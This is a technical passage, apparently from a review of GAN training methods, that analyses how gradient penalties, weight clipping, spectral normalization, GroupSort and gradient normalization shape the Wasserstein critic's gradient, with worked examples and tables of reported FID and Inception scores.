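The gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues uses the target $k_0=1$, so the slope falls to 1 rather than 0 as the two distributions merge. For $\lambda=10$ and a remaining distance of 0.001, the slope is 1.00005. Mescheder and colleagues prove that the Dirac-GAN with this target does not converge for any fixed learning rate and fixed numbers of steps. They acknowledge that the method has worked well in practice and leave the reason to future research.

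For full-sized GANs, Mescheder and colleagues propose penalizing the squared gradient only at the real samples ($R_1$) or only at the generated samples ($R_2$). *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives the same reason for such penalties, that a nonzero gradient when the distributions match makes the generator oscillate around the right answer. The local convergence theorem of Mescheder and colleagues assumes that the generator can reproduce the data exactly, and it covers only training that starts close enough to the equilibrium with small enough learning rates.

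Their experiments suggest that the penalty also helps further from equilibrium. On four two-dimensional datasets, with six network designs, training with $R_1$ or $R_2$ produced samples slightly closer to the data than unregularized training or the penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues. On the thousand classes of ImageNet and on 1,024 by 1,024 pixel celebrity portraits, unregularized training soon collapsed to a few kinds of image, while training with $R_1$ was stable.

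### Mass that should stay where it is

The critic's slope is also the same whether all the generated mass at a point has to move or only some of it. Take two points on a line, A at 0 and B at 1. A holds 0.7 of the generated mass and 0.3 of the real mass, and B holds the reverse. Only 0.4 of the mass has to move from A to B. The critic maximizes

$$0.3f(A)+0.7f(B)-0.7f(A)-0.3f(B) = 0.4\,\big(f(B)-f(A)\big),$$

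so it makes $f(B)-f(A)$ as large as it can, which is 1, and climbs from A to B at full slope. All 0.7 of the generated mass at A gets the same push, including the 0.3 that should stay.

The critic $f(x)=x$ is optimal, but it pushes the generated samples at B to the right, away from every real sample. If a generator step moves all the generated samples right by 0.1, the Wasserstein-1 distance rises from 0.40 to 0.42. The theorem that a small step along the critic's gradient reduces the distance does not apply here, because it requires the distance to have a derivative. Shifting all the generated samples left also raises the distance, which therefore has a sharp minimum at their current position and no derivative there.

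Another optimal critic peaks at B, so the samples there don't move. The step of 0.1 then lowers the distance to 0.39, whereas moving only the surplus would have lowered it to 0.36. The 0.7 of generated mass that was at A now sits between the two points, and the optimal transport plan moves 0.3 of it back to A and 0.4 on to B. Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017) show in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs* that no optimal critic is differentiable at a point whose mass has to leave in two different directions, so the next gradient is undefined.

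The same thing happens with smooth, overlapping distributions. Petzka and colleagues consider real data from a Gaussian centred at 0 and generated data split equally between Gaussians centred at −1 and 1, all with a standard deviation of 1. They prove that $f(x)=-|x|$ is an optimal critic. Its gradient has magnitude 1 and points towards 0 everywhere except at 0 itself, so it pushes generated samples towards the centre regardless of where they are. Yet just over half of the generated samples lie within about 1.09 of the centre, where real data are already more common than generated data. A transport plan that leaves the shared mass in place needs to move only about 21% of the total.

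*Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* (2021) notes that the gradient of an exact Wasserstein-1 critic does not encode the speed of transport or the amount of mass. Penalizing the steepest slope makes the gradient's length depend on $W_1$, but $W_1$ is a single total for the whole distribution. It is 0.4 whether 0.4 of the mass has to move 1 unit or 0.004 of the mass has to move 100 units.

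### Samples that already match

With a third point, C, at 10, half the generated mass is at A and half at C, while half the real mass is at B and half at C. The generator therefore already places the correct mass at C. In the Wasserstein loss, the real and generated mass at C multiply the same score with opposite signs, so $f(C)$ cancels out and only the Lipschitz constraint limits it. C is 10 units from A and 9 from B, so if $f(A)=0$ and $f(B)=1$, $f(C)$ must be within 10 of 0 and within 9 of 1. Any $f(C)$ from −8 to 10 is therefore optimal.

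The slope at C can be anything from −1 to 1. The critic $f(x)=x$ pushes the samples at C to the right as hard as it pushes the samples at A, while a critic that turns down after B pushes the samples at C to the left. The theorems of Zhou and colleagues do not cover C, because they apply only to points where changing the score would change the loss. Zhou and colleagues remark that for the Wasserstein loss, changing the score has no first-order effect exactly where the real and generated densities are equal. Their penalty on the steepest slope only narrows the range. With $\lambda=1$ it gives $k=0.25$ here, so the slope at C can still be anything from −0.25 to 0.25 until the samples at A reach B.

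Arbitrary scores can be harmless. In an example by Petzka and colleagues, two generated samples each have a real partner one unit away, and each is $\sqrt2$ from the other's partner. The critic can raise or lower the scores of one pair by up to 0.41 relative to the other and still be optimal, but its slope within each pair stays 1.

Strictly convex losses, such as those of the original and least-squares GANs, reduce the problem at C. Where real and generated mass are equal, these losses have a single best score, midway between "real" and "generated". If the matching mass fills an interval and the Lipschitz limit allows that score throughout, the critic is flat there, so the generated samples don't move. If the matching mass is at a single point, the loss determines the critic's score there but not its slope.

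A zero-centred penalty at the samples would also flatten the critic at C. But if the critic were exact and fully flexible, the penalty would flatten it at A too, where the slope is needed, because the critic could be flat in a tiny neighbourhood of each sample and climb at full slope everywhere else with almost no increase in its loss. The Dirac-GAN avoids this problem because its critic is a straight line, which has the same slope at the samples as between them. In a real network, the penalty therefore depends on the architecture to prevent abrupt changes in slope.

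### How the loss changes the slope

The choice of loss also affects how the gradient's length varies with distance. Consider one generated and one real sample a distance $d$ apart, with the penalty $\lambda k^2$ and a discriminator loss that treats real and generated samples symmetrically, $\phi_g(t)=\phi_r(-t)=\phi(t)$. The critic climbs in a straight line from $-kd/2$ to $kd/2$, so its loss is $2\phi(-kd/2)+\lambda k^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

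$$k = \frac{d\,\phi'(-kd/2)}{2\lambda}.$$

For the Wasserstein loss, $\phi'=1$ and the slope is $d/(2\lambda)$. For the least-squares loss with targets $-\alpha$ and $+\alpha$, $\phi(t)=(t+\alpha)^2$, so $\phi'(-kd/2)=2\alpha-kd$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{2\alpha d}{2\lambda+d^2}.$$

If each squared error has a factor of ½, $4\lambda$ replaces $2\lambda$, which gives the slope of 0.46 found earlier for $d=3$. The table gives the slope for four losses with $\alpha=\lambda=1$. The hinge loss, $\phi(t)=\max(0,t+\alpha)$, is zero once a score has passed its target.

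| Distance $d$ | Wasserstein | Original GAN | Least-squares | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

All four critics' gradients point straight at the real sample, but only the Wasserstein critic's slope keeps growing with distance. Under the other three losses, the gain from separating the scores further shrinks as they move apart. The least-squares slope peaks at $d=\sqrt{2\lambda}$ and then falls roughly as $2\alpha/d$, so samples far from the data get a weak signal. The slope can be 0.20 both when the real sample is 0.2 away and when it is 10 away.

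This may matter less in practice than it appears from the table, because Adam largely cancels a change of scale shared by all gradients. Zhou and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 for 200,000 iterations with each of these losses, picking the best of four values of $\lambda$. They scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of an image classifier's features on real and generated images; lower is better. The least-squares loss scored 15.90, the original GAN loss 16.47, the hinge loss 16.52 and the Wasserstein loss 18.35.

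### When the critic reaches its targets

Even when the critic's slope is capped at $k$, the least-squares loss can make its gradient uninformative again. If the real and generated samples are a distance $d$ apart and $kd<2\alpha$, the critic cannot reach both targets. It gets as close as it can by climbing from the generated sample to the real one at full slope $k$, so its gradient at the generated sample points to the real one. If $kd>2\alpha$, the critic can reach both targets, and its gradient at the generated sample can point in any direction.

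Once $kd$ exceeds $2\alpha$, the critic can reach both targets without climbing at its maximum slope all the way from the generated sample to the real one. Take $k=1$, $\alpha=1$ and $d=10$, so the score has to rise by 2 over a distance of 10. The critic can stay flat for 4 units, climb for 2 and stay flat for the last 4, which gives zero loss and zero gradient at both samples. It can also descend for 4 units from −1 to −5 and then climb for 6 to +1. The loss is again zero, but the critic's gradient now pushes the generated sample away from the real one at full strength.

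If a penalty replaces the cap, two samples never reach this state, because $kd = 2\alpha d^2/(2\lambda+d^2)$ is always below $2\alpha$. With samples at several distances, a sample can still reach it, as the one at −100 did earlier.

The hinge loss has the same limit. It gives a generated sample $x$ a reason to score lower only while $f(x)>-\alpha$, and a real sample $y$ a reason to score higher only while $f(y)<\alpha$. If both hold, then $f(y)-f(x)<2\alpha$. For two samples that bound each other, the difference in scores is $k\|y-x\|$, so the condition is

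$$k\,\|y-x\| < 2\alpha.$$

Zhou and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, as $2\alpha<k\|y-x\|$ for every real $y$ and generated $x$. In that case the critic has slack and its slope at the samples is arbitrary. Their argument that a suitable $\lambda$ avoids this for bounded data requires the corrected inequality.

### Small Lipschitz constants

For images, the condition requires a very small $k$. Two colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with values between −1 and 1, can be up to 111 units apart. With $\alpha=1$, $k$ must therefore be below 0.018 to guarantee that no pair reaches its targets.

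This helps explain results in *How does Lipschitz Regularization Influence GAN Training?* (Qin, Mitra and Wonka, 2018), which argues that a small Lipschitz constant mainly affects the loss. An all-black and an all-white image of $m$ by $n$ pixels are $\sqrt{12mn}$ apart, the largest possible distance, so the scores of a critic with Lipschitz constant $k$ span at most $k\sqrt{12mn}$. Over a short enough range, any smooth loss is almost a straight line, so it acts like the Wasserstein loss.

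Qin and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of face photographs, at 64 by 64 pixels. They used spectral normalization and multiplied each of the critic's four layers by a factor $s$, which gives the critic a Lipschitz constant of roughly $s^4$. The table shows the derivative of squared error over the scores that occurred in training.

| Factor $s$ | Approximate $k$ | Derivative of squared error | Least-squares FID | Wasserstein FID |
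|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.96 to 1.05 | 12.14 | 17.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.62 to 1.24 | 8.85 | 8.48 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.83 to 3.76 | 5.69 | 9.41 |
| 5 | 625 | −4.92 to 24.04 | 12.40 | 9.03 |
| 50 | 6,250,000 | not given | 399.39 | 7.82 |

At $s=0.25$, scores can differ by at most about 0.87, less than the gap of 1 between the least-squares targets, so no pair of images can reach both. At $s=50$, the least-squares GAN fails completely. The Wasserstein GAN is unharmed, as Lemma 15 suggests, since a larger $k$ only multiplies its loss by a constant.

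To separate the effect of the loss from that of the network, Qin and colleagues replaced each loss $L(t)$ with $L(\beta t)/\beta$, which makes the loss nearly linear when $\beta$ is tiny without changing the critic's constraint. With $s=50$ and $\beta=10^{-25}$, a least-squares loss centred on zero recovered to an FID of 8.51. On handwritten digits with $s=1$, raising $\beta$ to $10^5$ worsened the least-squares FID from 4.42 to 260. The shape of the loss over the range of scores therefore matters more than the size of the Lipschitz constant.

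Qin and colleagues' stronger claim, that losses succeed only when they are almost linear, does not fit their own results. The best least-squares result in the table came at $s=1$, where the derivative ranged from −0.83 to 3.76. With $s=50$, a moderate $\beta$ of $10^{-9}$ gave an FID of 5.68, better than the 8.51 of the fully linear version. They attribute the weaker results of linear losses to drifting scores, which a curved loss prevents, and the poor results at small $s$ to a constant in the optimizer that slows training when gradients are tiny.

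All these critics were trained for only one step per generator step, so they were far from exact. The experiments show that the loss and the Lipschitz limit have to suit each other, but not whether the failures at large $s$ came from critics that were flat at the samples or from the uneven and sometimes huge derivatives that Qin and colleagues blame.

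## How clipping, normalization and penalties change the critic's gradient

A neural network does not automatically satisfy a Lipschitz constraint, so a Wasserstein GAN needs a rule that limits the critic's slope during training. Some rules act on the critic's weights and others on its gradient at sampled points. The generator is trained against the resulting critic, which can differ a lot from the exact critic in the theorems.

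### Weight clipping

The original Wasserstein GAN clips every critic weight to an interval $[-c, c]$ after each update. This bounds the critic's Lipschitz constant, but the bound depends heavily on the network. A layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs can multiply distances by at most $c\sqrt{mn}$, a limit it reaches when every weight equals $c$. ReLU never increases distances, so the critic's slope is at most the product of the layers' limits. With 12 layers the product contains $c^{12}$, so making $c$ ten times smaller lowers the bound by a factor of $10^{12}$.

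If every weight is clipped to $[-c, c]$, a hidden layer of 100 units can multiply a gradient by at most $100c$. Ten such layers can multiply it by up to $10^{10}$ when $c=0.1$, by 1 when $c=0.01$, and by $10^{-10}$ when $c=0.001$. The actual factor is usually far smaller. If the weights have random signs and half the ReLU units output zero, each layer multiplies the gradient by only about $7c$, so ten layers shrink it to 3% of its size even when $c=0.1$. Only a narrow range of thresholds keeps the gradient near its original size, and that range depends on the layer width and how the weights align.

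Gulrajani and colleagues trained Wasserstein GANs on the Swiss Roll, a two-dimensional spiral dataset, with 12 ReLU layers each in the generator and critic, and measured the gradient of the critic's loss at each layer. With clipping thresholds of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially as it passed back through the critic. The generator receives the gradient after it has passed through every critic layer, so it gets the full effect. Adam's rescaling cannot compensate once the gradients become tiny.

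Clipping also simplifies the critic's value surface. Gulrajani and colleagues fixed the generated data at the real data plus Gaussian noise and trained clipped critics to optimality on several toy datasets. The critics captured only a crude outline of the data, and clipping pushed most of their weights to the two ends of the clipping interval. Critics trained with a gradient penalty captured more of the data's structure, and their weights did not collect at the extremes.

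Petzka and colleagues prove that a clipped ReLU critic reaches the largest slope its threshold $c$ allows only if every weight after the first layer equals $c$ and each column of the first layer's matrix is entirely $c$ or entirely $-c$. (Their proof leaves out the factor $\sqrt m$ in each layer's limit, which does not affect the conclusion.) Such a critic depends on its input only through a single sum, $\pm x_1 \pm x_2 \pm \dots$, with fixed signs. In a plane, its gradient can point only along a diagonal, wherever the real data are. For an image, its gradient has the same magnitude for every pixel value. A trained critic need not reach this extreme, but the Wasserstein loss rewards steepness and so pushes it in that direction.

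*Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) summarizes a related objection from the work that introduced spectral normalization, which is that clipping lowers the rank of the weight matrices, so the critic uses fewer features to tell the distributions apart. In the extreme case above, every matrix has rank one.

Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output using the average and spread over the batch, partly reduces the problems with clipping. The original Wasserstein GAN experiments all used it. Gulrajani and colleagues found that very deep clipped critics often failed to converge even with it. They ran into similar problems with weight normalization, weight decay and limits on the norm of the weights, though they do not claim that every clipped critic has these problems.

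### The gradient penalty

Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a term in the critic's loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_g}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_r}[f(y)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\big(\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1\big)^2\Big], \qquad \hat x = \epsilon y + (1-\epsilon)x.$$

For each generated sample $x$ in a batch, the method draws a real sample $y$ and a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, then uses $\epsilon$ to pick a point $\hat x$ on the line between $x$ and $y$. It computes the critic's gradient at $\hat x$ and penalizes any difference between the gradient's length and 1. The default settings are a penalty weight of $\lambda=10$, five critic steps per generator step, and Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001, $\beta_1=0$ and $\beta_2=0.9$.

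The critic cannot use batch normalization with a gradient penalty, because the penalty treats each input separately and batch normalization makes each score depend on the whole batch. Gulrajani and colleagues recommend layer normalization, which works on one sample at a time. The critic's update also involves second derivatives of the activation function. Gulrajani and colleagues could not train networks with ELU, whose derivative has a kink, until they replaced it with a similar smooth function, but ReLU worked even though its derivative jumps.

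The gradient penalty uses points on lines between real and generated samples because, in theory, an optimal critic has slope 1 along the lines that join samples paired by the optimal transport plan. That pairing is unknown, so the method pairs samples at random. With a batch of 64, it penalizes the slope at only 64 points per critic step.

Zhou and colleagues argue that it is enough to check the limit on the lines between real and generated samples, because a critic that respects it on all of these lines has every property their theorems need. But training checks only a few points on a few of the lines. Miyato and colleagues, who introduced spectral normalization, also object that the penalty depends on where the generated samples currently are, so its earlier effect can wear off as the generator changes and the lines move.

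### Two hundred architectures

To test whether the penalty made training more reliable, Gulrajani and colleagues sampled 200 random architectures. They varied the activation function, the depth (4, 8, 12 or 20 layers), the number of filters and the use of normalization, separately for the generator and the critic. They trained each architecture on 32 by 32 pixel ImageNet images for 100,000 generator steps, once with the penalty and once as a standard GAN.

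A run succeeded if its Inception score exceeded a threshold. This score is high when an image classifier is confident about each generated image and the labels it assigns vary across images. For comparison, the paper's standard DCGAN scored 7.24.

| Threshold | Successes out of 200 with the penalty | Successes out of 200 as a standard GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 192 |
| 3.0 | 198 | 111 |
| 5.0 | 189 | 42 |
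| 7.0 | 109 | 6 |
| 9.0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 7.0, 104 architectures succeeded only as penalized Wasserstein GANs, and one succeeded only as a standard GAN. This is strong evidence that the penalized Wasserstein GAN tolerates many more designs, but the two methods differ in their losses and Adam settings as well as in the penalty. Gulrajani and colleagues also say they designed the set to show a regime where their method succeeds.

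Gulrajani and colleagues trained seven architectures on photographs of bedrooms, including a DCGAN and one with 101 layers in each network. Only the Wasserstein GAN with the gradient penalty trained all seven successfully with one set of hyperparameters. Some were unstable or collapsed when trained with clipping, with the least-squares loss or with the original loss. On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty gave a better Inception score than clipping, and did so faster, even with the same optimizer and learning rate.

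### Penalizing only slopes above 1

The constraint allows any slope up to 1, but the two-sided penalty also applies to slopes below 1. Petzka and colleagues object that a good critic sometimes has to be less steep. In their example, the real data lie around 0 with generated data on both sides, and the optimal critic $-|x|$ has a sharp peak at 0. A smooth approximation has to level off at the peak, which increases the penalty. Pairing real and generated samples at random makes this worse, because the theory does not specify the slope on a line between samples that optimal transport does not match.

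Their *one-sided* penalty replaces the squared term with $\max(0, \|\nabla f(\hat x)\|-1)^2$. On the Swiss Roll with $\lambda=10$, the two-sided penalty gave neither a good critic nor a good generator, while the one-sided penalty gave a good critic within a few iterations. Lowering $\lambda$ to 1 stabilized the two-sided version. On CIFAR-10, Petzka and colleagues recorded the best Inception score that each version reached in 100,000 iterations:

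| $\lambda$ | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.78 | 8.02 |
| 5 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 7.84 | 7.99 |
| 100 | 7.55 | 7.82 |
| 200 | 7.47 | 7.72 |

The one-sided version came out ahead each time, but at $\lambda=5$ the gap is smaller than the spread between sets of sampled images. With class labels and $\lambda=10$, the two-sided version was slightly ahead, at 8.54 against 8.46. Gulrajani and colleagues had tried the one-sided penalty on 174 random architectures and reported that the two-sided version won 100 trials and the one-sided version 77, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The two counts add up to three more than the number of architectures.)

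The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided penalty seems to matter little at the usual $\lambda$ and more at large ones. Petzka and colleagues found that at $\lambda=5$, slopes below 1 contributed almost nothing to the two-sided penalty during training, so the two versions were nearly the same.

### A different transport problem

A penalty discourages steep slopes but does not forbid them, so the critic's slope exceeds 1 wherever this increases its score gap by more than it increases the penalty. *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, by Milne and Nachman, derives how far the slope exceeds 1 for the one-sided penalty, assuming that both distributions have bounded densities.

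In ordinary optimal transport, moving a unit of mass costs the same however much other mass takes the same route. In *congested transport*, crowded routes cost more, as in city traffic. Let $\tau(x)$ be the amount of mass that passes through $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the density of the points where the method checks the slope. With $\lambda$ as in the formula above, the penalized critic's best objective equals the smallest possible value of

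$$\int \Big[\tau(x) + \frac{\tau(x)^2}{4\lambda\,q(x)}\Big]\,dx.$$

The first term alone would give the Wasserstein-1 distance. The second is the cost of congestion, and it is larger where the method rarely checks the slope. Wherever mass flows, the optimal critic's slope is

$$\|\nabla f(x)\| = 1 + \frac{\tau(x)}{2\lambda\,q(x)}.$$

On a line, the same calculation works for isolated points. Suppose all the generated mass is at 0, 90% of the real mass is at 1 and the other 10% is at 10. All the mass has to move from 0 to 1, but only a tenth of it continues to 10. Most random pairs join 0 to 1, so the penalty is sampled often on that interval and rarely beyond it. The density $q$ is 0.91 between 0 and 1 and 0.01 between 1 and 10. With $\lambda=10$, the critic's slope is about 1.05 on the first interval and 1.5 on the second. Its objective is about 2.15, while the Wasserstein-1 distance is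 1.9.

Milne and Nachman prove that this overestimate occurs for every $\lambda$ unless the two distributions are identical, and that it shrinks no faster than $1/\lambda$. Their results do not directly cover the two-sided penalty that most practitioners use. Petzka and colleagues show that the optimal losses of the two versions differ by at most $\lambda$, which is a loose bound at the default $\lambda$ of 10.

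The slope now carries some information about quantity, which the exact critic's slope lacks. Milne and Nachman suggest that samples that have farther to travel would therefore move faster, which might explain why the penalty trains generators faster than clipping does. They stress that this is intuition, not a proof. In the example on a line, this information does not help, because the samples bound for 1 and for 10 start from the same place, where the critic has the same slope for both, and the steep stretch lies where there are no generated samples yet.

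### Penalizing only the steepest point

The penalty of Zhou and colleagues, which they call MaxGP, keeps the random points on lines between real and generated samples but uses only the largest gradient among them:

$$\lambda\,\max_{\hat x}\,\|\nabla f(\hat x)\|^2.$$

This approximates the $\lambda k(f)^2$ term in their theory, which penalizes only the steepest slope. In the example on a line with $\lambda=1$, penalizing the average squared slope, as a zero-centred penalty does, gives a slope of about 0.55 next to the generated samples and 5 on the long stretch. Penalizing only the steepest slope gives 0.95 everywhere, which is an exact Wasserstein critic apart from its scale.

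In more dimensions, averaging the penalty can also change the gradient's direction. Zhou and colleagues compared the two rules on ten noise images and ten CIFAR-10 photographs. They "struggled for a long time" with the average and could not get a critic whose gradients led cleanly from the noise images to the photographs, but MaxGP produced one. The penalties of Gulrajani and colleagues and of Petzka and colleagues behaved like the zero-centred average. A likely reason is that 100 lines join the noise images to the photographs. With an averaged penalty, the critic can lower its loss by spreading its slope over all of them, so the gradient at a noise image can become a blend of ten directions. With MaxGP, a line below the maximum slope can get steeper without adding to the penalty, and the optimal critic reaches the maximum on the lines that limit its loss.

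MaxGP can greatly underestimate the critic's maximum slope because it samples only a few dozen points at a time. Zhou and colleagues tried keeping a list of the steepest points and adding them to each batch, but this usually brought little improvement. The choice of penalty mattered less on real images. With the Wasserstein loss on CIFAR-10, their version of the Gulrajani method had an FID of 18.86, and MaxGP had 18.35.

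### Spectral normalization

*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), by Miyato and colleagues, returns to limiting the weights, but limits each matrix as a whole. Every layer uses

$$\bar W = \frac{W}{\|W\|_2},$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of $W$, the most by which $W$ can stretch any vector. After the division no layer stretches a vector by more than 1, and neither does ReLU, so the critic's slope is at most 1 everywhere, without any sampling. The size of this limit does not depend on width or depth, which removes the main problem of clipping.

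Spectral normalization sets an upper limit on the critic's slope, but the actual slope can be much lower. Dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value sets the layer's largest stretch to 1 and leaves the others between 0 and 1. When the gradient passes back through the layer, its components along those other directions shrink. The gradient also gets shorter at each ReLU unit that outputs zero.

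*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves a limit on networks whose weight matrices never lengthen a vector and whose activation function acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1, as ReLU does. If such a network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it is linear. A nonlinear critic of this kind must therefore have a gradient shorter than 1 over part of its input space.

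Normalizing each layer's weights to norm 1 limits a ReLU critic's slope to at most 1, but it can also keep the critic from reaching that limit. For example, a ReLU network computes $|x|$ as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, with first-layer weights $(1,-1)$ and second-layer weights $(1,1)$, each of norm $\sqrt2$. Normalizing both layers divides the output by 2, giving $|x|/2$, which has a slope of only ½ for positive $x$. With one hidden layer, no choice of normalized weights gives a steeper multiple of $|x|$.

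Anil and colleagues measured the loss on pairs of distributions whose Wasserstein distance is exactly 1 and whose optimal critic is a cone. In 128 to 512 dimensions, ReLU critics with three or seven layers found a gap of only 0.46 to 0.60. They also froze GAN generators trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, and trained new critics with three layers of 720 units to estimate the distance to the real data:

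| Activation | Weight constraint | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Spectral normalization | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| ReLU | All singular values near 1 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| Sorting in groups of 9 | Spectral normalization | 1.70 | 1.41 |
| Sorting in groups of 9 | All singular values near 1 | 2.31 | 2.23 |

Every critic here has a slope of at most 1, so no estimate exceeds the true distance, and the largest estimate is the closest. On the digits, the spectrally normalized ReLU critic's score therefore rose at most 41% as much along the transport rays as an optimal critic's would.

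Anil and colleagues plotted critics trained on three neighbouring cones and found that those with ordinary activations gained slope by distorting the surface. A lower slope would be harmless if the whole surface shrank evenly, but this distortion changes the gradient's direction. Raising the Lipschitz limit cannot repair the distortion, because the optimal critics for different limits differ only in scale.

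### Can the same method prevent vanishing gradients?

*Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (2020) argues that spectral normalization prevents exploding and vanishing gradients. It links the method to LeCun initialization, an older rule for choosing starting weights so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. It also reports that a strict version of the method performs poorly without extra tuning because its gradients vanish, while the version by Miyato and colleagues needs no extra tuning.

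For convolutional layers, Miyato and colleagues' version of spectral normalization rearranges the filter weights into an ordinary matrix and normalizes that. The convolution itself can stretch a signal more than this matrix does, so a layer can still amplify a gradient somewhat and make up for losses in other layers. A strict version normalizes the convolution itself, so each layer can only preserve or shorten the gradient. If each of 12 layers kept 80% of the gradient's length, about 7% would be left at the input.

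In *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wu, Shuai and colleagues prove that when no layer stretches distances, adding a layer cannot raise the network's Lipschitz constant. They also note that GANs tend to collapse when spectral normalization is combined with the Wasserstein loss, and suggest that a lower Lipschitz constant is the reason.

*Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* argues that spectral normalization can keep the gradient in a workable range. This is consistent with the measurements by Anil and colleagues, in which the critic is much less steep than the exact critic and does not closely match its shape, because a slope of 0.4 is still far from a vanishing gradient.

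### Layers that preserve the gradient's length

Anil and colleagues' alternative preserves the gradient's length through every layer. They replace each weight matrix with the nearest one whose singular values are all 1, using an iterative procedure called Björck orthonormalization. Two or three iterations per pass were enough during training, and they used 15 or more at the end to tighten the constraint.

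The activation they use, *GroupSort*, divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of a gradient passing back through it. With groups of two, a two-layer network whose weight matrices both have norm 1 can compute $|x|$ exactly. The first layer turns $x$ into $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorting gives $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and output weights of $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ return $|x|$.

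On the cones, sorting whole layers reached the full distance of 1.00 in every case. Anil and colleagues prove that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function when the limit on the weights applies to the largest row sum of absolute values. They leave open whether the same holds for the norm used in spectral normalization. They also trained Wasserstein GANs with such critics, but left a closer study to future work.

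Recent work has developed these networks mainly outside GANs. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that a class of 1-Lipschitz residual networks, which add each layer's output to its input, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function of $d$ numbers with a width of only $d+3$. Sorting in pairs is one of the building blocks of these networks. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) used GroupSort networks to solve partial differential equations in many dimensions, with a method that needs a network with a known Lipschitz limit. For GAN critics, these results show that a strictly constrained network can represent the right surface, but not that training finds it.

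### Gradient normalization

Wu, Shuai and colleagues constrain the critic's output instead of its layers. They train an ordinary network $f$ and use as the score

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\| + |f(x)|}.$$

In a network with ReLU or another piecewise linear activation, $\nabla f$ is constant within each linear piece, so differentiating $\hat f$ there gives

$$\|\nabla \hat f(x)\| = \left(\frac{\|\nabla f(x)\|}{\|\nabla f(x)\| + |f(x)|}\right)^2 \le 1.$$

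The rule needs no penalty weight or sampled lines, and the critic does not become less steep as layers are added. Wu and colleagues report better FID and Inception scores on four datasets than existing methods achieve with the same architectures.

Gradient normalization produces scores that are far from a Wasserstein critic's. The gradient of the normalized score $\hat f$ points the same way as that of the raw score $f$, so normalization changes only the gradient's length at each sample. That length is 1 only where $f$ is zero. With one generated and one real sample a distance $d$ apart, and a linear raw score that crosses zero halfway between them, the slope at the generated sample is $1/(1+d/2)^2$. This is 0.16 for $d=3$, 0.028 for $d=10$ and 0.0004 for $d=100$. The normalized score also lies between −1 and 1, so the gap between real and generated scores cannot exceed 2, however far apart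 the data are. Wu and colleagues regard the near-zero gradient of a saturated discriminator as a safeguard against exploding gradients, but it also brings back the vanishing gradient that the Wasserstein loss avoids.

The proof also has a gap at the boundaries between linear pieces, where the raw gradient jumps. For example, a ReLU network with one extra unit can represent a function that equals $f(x)=x$ up to $x=1$ and has slope 3 after that. The raw score keeps rising through $x=1$, but the normalized score drops from $1/(1+1)=0.5$ just below that point to $1/(3+1)=0.25$ just above it. The normalized score's slope is below 1 on both sides of the jump, but the jump itself means that the normalized score has no finite Lipschitz constant.

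## Tests of critic gradients on known transport problems and image data

None of these rules produces an exact critic. The quality of a GAN's images is a poor measure of the error in its critic's gradients, because it also depends on the generator, the optimizer and the length of training. A direct test compares the critic's gradient at each generated sample with the correct gradient, but the correct gradient is unknown for ordinary photographs.

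Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, avoided this problem by choosing a critic first and then building a pair of distributions for which it is optimal.

### Choosing the critic first

Their critic has the form

$$u(x) = \min_n \big\{\|x-a_n\| + b_n\big\}.$$

Each term is a cone of slope 1 whose tip is at height $b_n$ above the point $a_n$, and $u$ equals the lowest cone at each point. $u$ therefore has slope 1 everywhere except at the tips and at the creases where two cones meet. The transport rays are the straight lines from a tip to a crease.

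Korotin and colleagues make generated samples by sliding each real sample along its ray towards the tip. A sample at a fraction $t$ of the ray's length moves to the fraction $t^p$, with $p>1$. For example, a line with a single cone at 0 has $u(x)=|x|$. If the real data are uniform on [−1, 1] and $p=8$, the real sample at 0.8 produces a generated sample at about 0.17, and the average distance moved is $\tfrac12-\tfrac19\approx 0.39$.

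The critic $u$ gives each generated sample and its real partner scores that differ by the distance between them, so its gap equals the average distance moved. No critic can have a gap larger than the average distance of any transport plan. So $u$ is an optimal critic, and moving every sample back to where it came from is an optimal plan. The correct gradient at a generated sample is the unit vector pointing away from the tip. In the example, this is +1 at 0.17 and −1 at −0.17.

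Every optimal critic has this gradient at almost every generated sample if the distributions have densities and every sample has to move. These conditions rule out corners at the generated samples and mass that already matches, which left the exact critic's slope undetermined earlier.

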